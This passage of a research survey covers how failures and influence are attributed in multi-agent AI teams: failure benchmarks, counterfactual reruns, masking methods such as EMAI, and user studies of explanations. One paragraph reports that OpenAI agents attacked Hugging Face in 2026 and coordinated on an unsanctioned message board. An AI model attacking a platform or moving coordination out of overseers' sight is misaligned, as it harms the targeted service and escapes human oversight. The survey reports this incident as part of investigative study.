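The definition is also ambiguous, because which step is decisive depends on what counts as a correction. If the first agent to speak could have given the right answer, replacing its message with that answer would fix almost any run, and the first step would almost always be decisive. Annotators presumably have a smaller correction in mind, but how small is a matter of judgement. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline action, with the best possible action as the baseline.

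*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, labels failures by experiment. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and keeps the run if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures, whose causes are much less open to dispute because the original runs succeeded without the errors. On the 300 text runs that Deng and colleagues used, their method found the step with the inserted error 80.3% of the time, while simply asking a model about the whole log gave around 70%. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than errors teams make on their own, so these scores are weaker evidence of how well a method would do on ordinary failures.

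### Counterfactuals on paper and counterfactuals in a rerun

Many of these methods are described as counterfactual, but often a language model only predicts how the changed run would go. In the last stage of Liao and colleagues' method, "counterfactual verification", a model is asked whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* similarly prompts a model to carry out counterfactual attribution on a log. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step by a rerun in which the environment and all the agents respond to a corrected action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper's judge estimates the result from the log instead of performing that rerun.

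Such a judgement can be a good guess about where to look. But it can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure, and a model may find a step suspicious because it knows how the run ended. A rerun can prove the guess wrong. Ma and colleagues tested suspicions about three sets of tasks in this way. In the table, "partly validated" means that the edit was followed and brought the team closer to its goal without enough successes, and "refuted" that it was followed and made little difference:

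| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research from Who&When | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| General-assistant questions from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier general-assistant questions | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

One suspicion was refuted because the web-searching agent had already opened the data file it was thought to have missed, and telling it to open the file again didn't help. Most inconclusive cases arose because an agent didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one, the observer's edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits solved three previously inconclusive cases.

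The validated share is highest for the easier questions, which the team is also most likely to get right by chance. The team had answered 19 of those 45 questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 2 of the 28 web-research tasks. Ma and colleagues compare their edits with two methods that ask the team to criticize and revise its final answer, neither of which turned a failed run into a success. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how often the team would have succeeded if rerun from the same step without an edit.

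A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited message caused the failure. If the web-searching agent can't read one site, telling the coordinator to suggest another may make the run succeed, even though the coordinator's original instruction was reasonable. A failed edit rules out only that repair, since a different one at the same step might have worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's method, REFLECT, inserts a repair message at the suspected step and compares the result with two controls: a meaningless message at the same step and a repair message at the wrong step. If the controls work just as well, the suspected step probably wasn't special.

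Reruns and log-reading can be combined. *AgenTracer* uses replays and inserted errors to label a large set of failures, then trains a small model to recognize the responsible step from the log alone. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by intervening on it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *CausalFlow* reruns the later steps where it can and predicts them where it can't, so a reader needs to know which kind of evidence a score rests on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that none of the rerun methods they reviewed reported how closely a restored run matched the original.

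### Coordination without reruns

Sometimes investigators have only logs to study. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had to work out how the agents had affected one another from records that included their posts on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

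Measures of prediction can be calculated from a log. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) defines one agent's influence on another as a form of transfer entropy, and calculates it separately for messages, shared memory, tools and the way agents carry out their tasks. The paper calls this causal influence, but it measures prediction, so a common cause like the hidden beacon can produce a positive value even when neither agent influences the other.

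Other measures describe the whole group. *Information decomposition* divides what the agents' actions reveal about the group's next state into three parts: what one agent reveals alone, what several reveal redundantly, and what only their combination reveals, called *synergy*. The two-man saw is an example of synergy. Riedl applied this method to language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ten agents in the experiment each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know how many others there were or what the others had guessed, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

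Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time, but their members' guesses were poorly aligned. Telling agents to think about the others made the group's behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when synergy and alignment occurred together. Riedl assigned the instructions at random, so differences between the conditions can be attributed to the instructions. The link between synergy and performance is less certain, because groups that showed more of both may have differed in other ways.

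Agents in this game can also align without responding to each other. All ten receive the feedback "too high" and may lower their guesses together, just as two agents may follow the same beacon. One agent can affect the others only by changing that feedback. If the sum is 20 above the target, an agent that lowers its guess by 5 doesn't affect the others in that round, because the feedback is still "too high". An observer could measure one agent's influence by randomizing its guess in some rounds.

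## Do influence explanations help human observers?

An influence score can be correct without helping the person who reads it, and people can like a display that is wrong. Researchers can test an explanation in several ways. A *fidelity* test checks whether the explanation matches what the agents do when someone intervenes on them. In a *preference* test, people say whether they find the explanation clear, convincing or useful. In an *accuracy* test, people answer questions about the team that have known answers, and researchers count how many they get right. Fidelity tests are the most common for displays of influence, and accuracy tests are the least common.

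### Which agents can act at random?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a fidelity test and a preference test on the EMAI method in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*. They call an agent important if the team's reward would change a lot when the agent acted at random. Testing every agent separately at every step would take too long, so EMAI learns a faster way to identify the important ones.

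EMAI pairs each agent in a trained team with a second program, a *masking agent*. At each step, the masking agent receives the same observation as its partner and either leaves the partner's action alone or replaces it with a random one. The masking agents train together to keep this difference small:

$$\big|\,J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{masked}})\,\big|,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the team's normal expected return, estimated from 500 games, and $J(\pi^{\text{masked}})$ is its return with the random actions. They also earn a small bonus for every action they randomize, since otherwise they could succeed by never randomizing anything. After training, the agents that EMAI is least likely to randomize at a given moment count as the most important. The method needs a simulator, but it doesn't need access to the agents' networks.

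Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation games. They compared it with three other ways of ranking agents: an earlier masking method called StateMask, the values that agents learn during training, and the gradients of the agents' networks. For the fidelity test, they randomized the action of the top-ranked agent at every step and calculated

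$$\frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|},$$

where $R_o$ is the team's normal reward, $R_e$ is its reward when the top-ranked agent acts at random, and $R_r$ is its reward when a randomly chosen agent does. If a team normally earns 20, drops to 18 when a random agent is disturbed and drops to 15 when the top-ranked one is, the score is 2.5. A score of 1 is no better than picking agents by lot.

Over 500 episodes per experiment, EMAI had the highest score on all seven tasks, beating the other methods by 11% to 118%. In the largest battle, with 27 agents against 30 enemies, the other methods scored close to 1 or below it.

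Chen and colleagues also tried two practical uses. In the attack test, they added noise to what the top-ranked agent observed. In the repair test, they collected actions that top-ranked agents had taken in high-scoring games, then substituted one whenever the top-ranked agent met a similar situation and was about to do something else. The table gives the average change in team reward, with the best of the other three methods for comparison:

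| Task | Attack, EMAI | Attack, best other | Repair, EMAI | Repair, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | −2.30 | −1.89 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
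| Navigation, covering landmarks | −23.57 | −18.14 | +12.57 | +10.56 |
| Navigation, with communication | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

In the preference test, 36 people watched replays in which each method had marked the agents it rated as important. Of the participants, 75% thought EMAI's marks were closer to their intuition, and 58% thought EMAI helped identify flaws in the team's strategy.

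### How much do these results show?

The fidelity test is partly circular, because it uses the same randomization that defines importance. EMAI learns which agents hurt the team's performance most when they act at random, and the test then makes those agents act at random. Not all of the other methods were built to predict that effect. EMAI could still have failed the test, because it learns to estimate each agent's effect instead of measuring it directly.

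The attack and repair tests are better evidence, since neither randomizes actions. An agent with noisy observations still follows its own policy, and a repaired agent takes an action that worked before. EMAI did better in all 14 comparisons. But the results don't include attacks or repairs on a randomly chosen agent, so we can't tell how much of each change came from choosing the right agent. In the repair test, some of the gain may come from the stock of good actions to copy. That stock also depends on which agents a method marks, so the methods differ in the actions they supply as well as in the agents they repair.

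EMAI can also mark an idle agent as important, because it compares the agent's actions with random ones, which may do damage. If D, the idle robot in the warehouse, is parked beside the loading bay, random moves would sometimes block B's deliveries, and EMAI would rank D highly. That ranking is useful to someone planning for faults, and D arguably does contribute by keeping out of the way, but it would mislead a viewer who takes "important" to mean "hard-working". To distinguish idle robots from working ones, the observer can run a second test that replaces each robot's action with standing still, which would reduce D's score to zero but leave B's high.

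The training objective and the fidelity score also use only the size of the difference in reward, not its sign. A footballer who keeps losing the ball could therefore rank as important, because the team would do *better* if that player moved at random.

EMAI may also rank redundant agents arbitrarily. If either B or C can deliver the crate, the masking agents can randomize the actions of one of them, but not both, without preventing the delivery. The objective barely favors one choice over the other, so a robot's rank could depend on chance variation in training. Training EMAI several times and comparing the rankings would show whether this happens.

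The preference test didn't ask questions with right answers, because nobody knows for certain which agents matter most in a trained StarCraft team. Preferences still matter, since people are unlikely to use a display they find baffling. But viewers may learn little from an explanation that matches their intuition. In the football example that Chen and colleagues describe, EMAI marked the player with the ball, then the one running to receive a pass, then the scorer. Most viewers would have watched those players anyway. The marks in the large battle are more informative. EMAI picked out soldiers on the flanks who spread out to half-encircle the enemy, which viewers could easily miss if they looked only at who was shooting whom.

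With 36 participants, each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points. In the study, 58% found EMAI helpful for spotting flaws, but the share among similar viewers could be anywhere from under half to nearly three-quarters. The study doesn't show whether any of that 58% found a real flaw.

### Marking moments instead of agents

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) also uses random actions, but to find critical moments instead of important agents. (It is unrelated to MAGIC, the training reward based on simulated futures.) Each agent learns when it can act at random without losing much reward, and the agents share the situations they have tried so that they don't all explore the same ones. This happens during training, so the method changes the agents it explains.

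One of its measures, "fidelity between agents", is 0.91 or 0.92 in four games, compared with 0.78 for StateMask. Despite the name, it measures how similarly the agents behave when they share the same critical states, so it could be high even if the states marked as critical were wrong for every agent.

A more relevant test randomizes actions at the moments each method marks as critical. Reward fell by 15.0–16.2% with MAGIC-MASK and by 10.1–14.9% with the four other methods. In the football game with three players against one and a keeper, MAGIC-MASK's average drop was 3.25 points, compared with 2.00 for EMAI. Maliha and Hougen say that a larger drop means a method has found more critical moments, but they contradict this by describing MAGIC-MASK's drops as the "smallest degradation" and as evidence of robustness. The comparison is also hard to interpret because MAGIC-MASK's agents had learned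 to play differently and earned higher rewards to begin with, so they may have had more reward to lose. Studies with people are still only planned.

### Does feeling informed mean being right?

In a study with 100 participants, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found that people's own ratings can't replace an accuracy test. They trained separate agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, then chose which goal the agent had. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

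| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most affected its next action | 22.5% |

Participants' accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they felt they understood an explanation. With the sentence about the next action, more confident participants were right less often.

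The reward forecast also shows how an explanation can succeed for a trivial reason. About half the time, participants correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, but they did little better than chance on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognize it from a minus sign. Similarly, viewers of an influence graph might find the leader by picking the thickest arrow, without learning anything else about the team.

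Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that studies should measure what people can do with an explanation and use their opinions as a complement. *XRL-Bench* (2024) instead recommends focusing on tests without people, such as fidelity and stability, because people tend to favour simple explanations and may reward persuasive ones. These biases are a good reason to distrust ratings but a weaker objection to accuracy tests, where a persuasive but wrong explanation would lower people's scores.

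### Tests with displays of several agents

*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a display about influence between agents. It uses Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need allies but only one can win. One part of the display shows how well each player can expect to do after a proposed move. Another shows which players' interests coincide, measured by the correlation between their results in simulated games.

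Twenty-three Diplomacy players rated how willing they would be to make each of two moves, before and after seeing an explanation. After seeing it, 65% were more willing to make the better move and 9% were less willing. For the worse move, 43% were less willing and none were more willing. Players also rated how well they understood the effects of their preferred move on friends and enemies, and this rating rose for 36% and fell for 5%.

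In a second game, three language-model agents suspected of a robbery sent each other messages and then accused or cleared one another. After seeing the display, 33 computer science students shifted towards the better message in 73% of cases. In 59% of cases, they changed their view of which agent was more trustworthy in the direction Orner and colleagues predicted.

The display changed people's minds, but it may not have made them more accurate. The "better" move was the one with the higher expected result in the same kind of simulation that produced the display. If the simulation had been wrong, people who followed it would have looked just as successful. No group answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some people may also have changed their answers because they had more time to think. In the robbery game, Orner and colleagues excluded five students who said they didn't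 understand the explanations, which removed the people the display had helped least.

The display of shared interests also shows correlation instead of influence. If a strong third player tends to attack two others at the same time, those two players' results will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Orner and colleagues say the figure can be read as friendliness only where one player's actions can affect the other's results.

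Some explanations of teams have improved people's answers to factual questions, but the two studies described here didn't test influence scores. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), participants answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly with a new kind of explanation and 0.6 with an older kind. The new explanations described why a team of robots couldn't carry out a requested plan, including tasks that needed several robots. The older ones described only the first obstacle and sometimes missed the need for cooperation, so much of the difference probably comes from whether the explanation contained the answer. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a similar test with search-and-rescue robots and paid participants a bonus for correct answers.

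People have also tried to name a team's leader without being given an explanation. In *Hiding Leader's Identity in Leader-Follower Navigation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Deka, Luo and colleagues showed about 30 people videos of identical-looking robots, only one of which knew the destination. People watched 50 videos for each of four ways of controlling the robots and scored points for naming the leader correctly and quickly. In ordinary teams, the leader usually travels in front. When the leader was trained to move among its followers, people were less accurate and less confident. In one run, a follower appeared to lead while the real leader was behind it.

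An influence graph could be most useful in a case like this, because it measures who responds to whom instead of who is in front. But a limited search found no study in which people used one to name a leader, and no study in which people tried to name a free-rider, with or without a graph.

### Treating an arrow as a hypothesis

Research on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, suggests that people may draw conclusions from such displays without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on game-playing agents and found 46 claims based on these maps. Only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

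Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims themselves. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball through to the top. The map lit up around the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the map should have highlighted the gap just as strongly after they moved the wall sideways, but the highlighting changed. In another game, they altered the score shown on the screen. Some alterations made the agent play much worse than others, but the map stayed almost the same.

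Influence scores have an advantage over saliency maps because they usually compare actions that the agent could really take. A saliency map typically comes from blurring or covering parts of an image, which can produce pictures that the game would never show. But an observer who sees an influence score still has to guess what the influence means, since B may be dodging A instead of following it. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such guesses as claims that an experiment could prove wrong. To test whether B is following A, the observer could send A in the wrong direction and check whether B goes there too.

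More detail won't necessarily prevent misreadings. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a position paper that reports no experiment, Jang and Sundar (2026) propose *coordination explanations* for AI systems that divide work among several agents. These describe how a system splits up a task, whether its agents work independently and how it settles their disagreements. Without them, Jang and Sundar warn, users may take agreement among the agents as proof that an answer is right, or trust an agent more because the system calls it a specialist. They also warn that long explanations can overwhelm people and make them check less, and suggest letting users choose what to see and when.

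An influence graph could supply part of an explanation of how a team coordinates. If four agents agree because three copied the first, arrows from the first agent would show that the team has one opinion instead of four. If all four agree because they read the same faulty web page, there may be no arrows between them, which would wrongly make their opinions look independent, so the graph has to include the web page as well.

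### An experiment with known roles

Researchers could test whether influence graphs help people by building teams in which each agent's role is known. In the warehouse, they could make one robot the leader by telling only that robot where to take the crates. They could train a reserve to step in only when a carrier stops, and a free-rider to avoid crates even when work remains. They could also include a robot with a flat battery to see whether people confuse inability with free-riding. Before showing the team to anyone, the researchers should confirm these roles by removing robots and redirecting the leader.

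The replays would also have to be free of easy clues. The leader should sometimes travel at the back, and the free-rider should sometimes drive around looking busy. Some teams should have no leader or no free-rider, so that "nobody" is sometimes the right answer. In some replays, a carrier should stop briefly so that the reserve has to help. Otherwise, people without the graph could not recognize the reserve, and any display that contained the answer would do better than no graph.

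Four separate groups could then watch the same replays:

| Group | What it sees with the replay | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | What people can work out for themselves |
| 2 | Number of crates and distance travelled for each robot | Whether simple counts are enough |
| 3 | The influence graph | Whether the graph adds anything |
| 4 | A false graph, with the robots' names shuffled | Whether people believe any graph they see |

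*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) is a precedent for using separate groups, which stops people from applying what they learn from one display to the next. Its main study gave each of 147 people one kind of explanation or, in a control group, only a summary of the agent's behaviour. A separate study of 50 people compared preferences.

Participants should name each robot's role, say how confident they are, and predict how many crates the team would deliver without a particular robot. The researchers can check the predictions by rerunning the simulation without that robot. The prediction question matters because someone could name the leader by finding the thickest arrow, but would need to understand more about the team to predict the effect of removing a robot.

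The study needn't be very large. Suppose people identify roles correctly 40% of the time without the graph and 55% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the study needs about 170 independent answers per group. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so each group needs more than 170 in practice. If each person answers 12 questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, each group needs about 30 people. Four groups would need 120 people, slightly more than Towers and colleagues recruited.

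An ordinary graph of pairwise influence will probably help people find a leader that travels at the back. But it could make them worse at recognizing the reserve, because a robot that hasn't had to step in may have no outgoing arrows, just like the free-rider. The researchers could test a second version that also shows what happens when several robots are missing, or adds each robot's Shapley value. Another version could put the scores into sentences, as MACIE does.

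If the false graph lowers people's accuracy as much as the real one raises it, people are following the arrows without checking them against the replay. In that case, a real graph would help only to the extent that its scores were accurate, and observers would need to see fidelity test results before relying on it.
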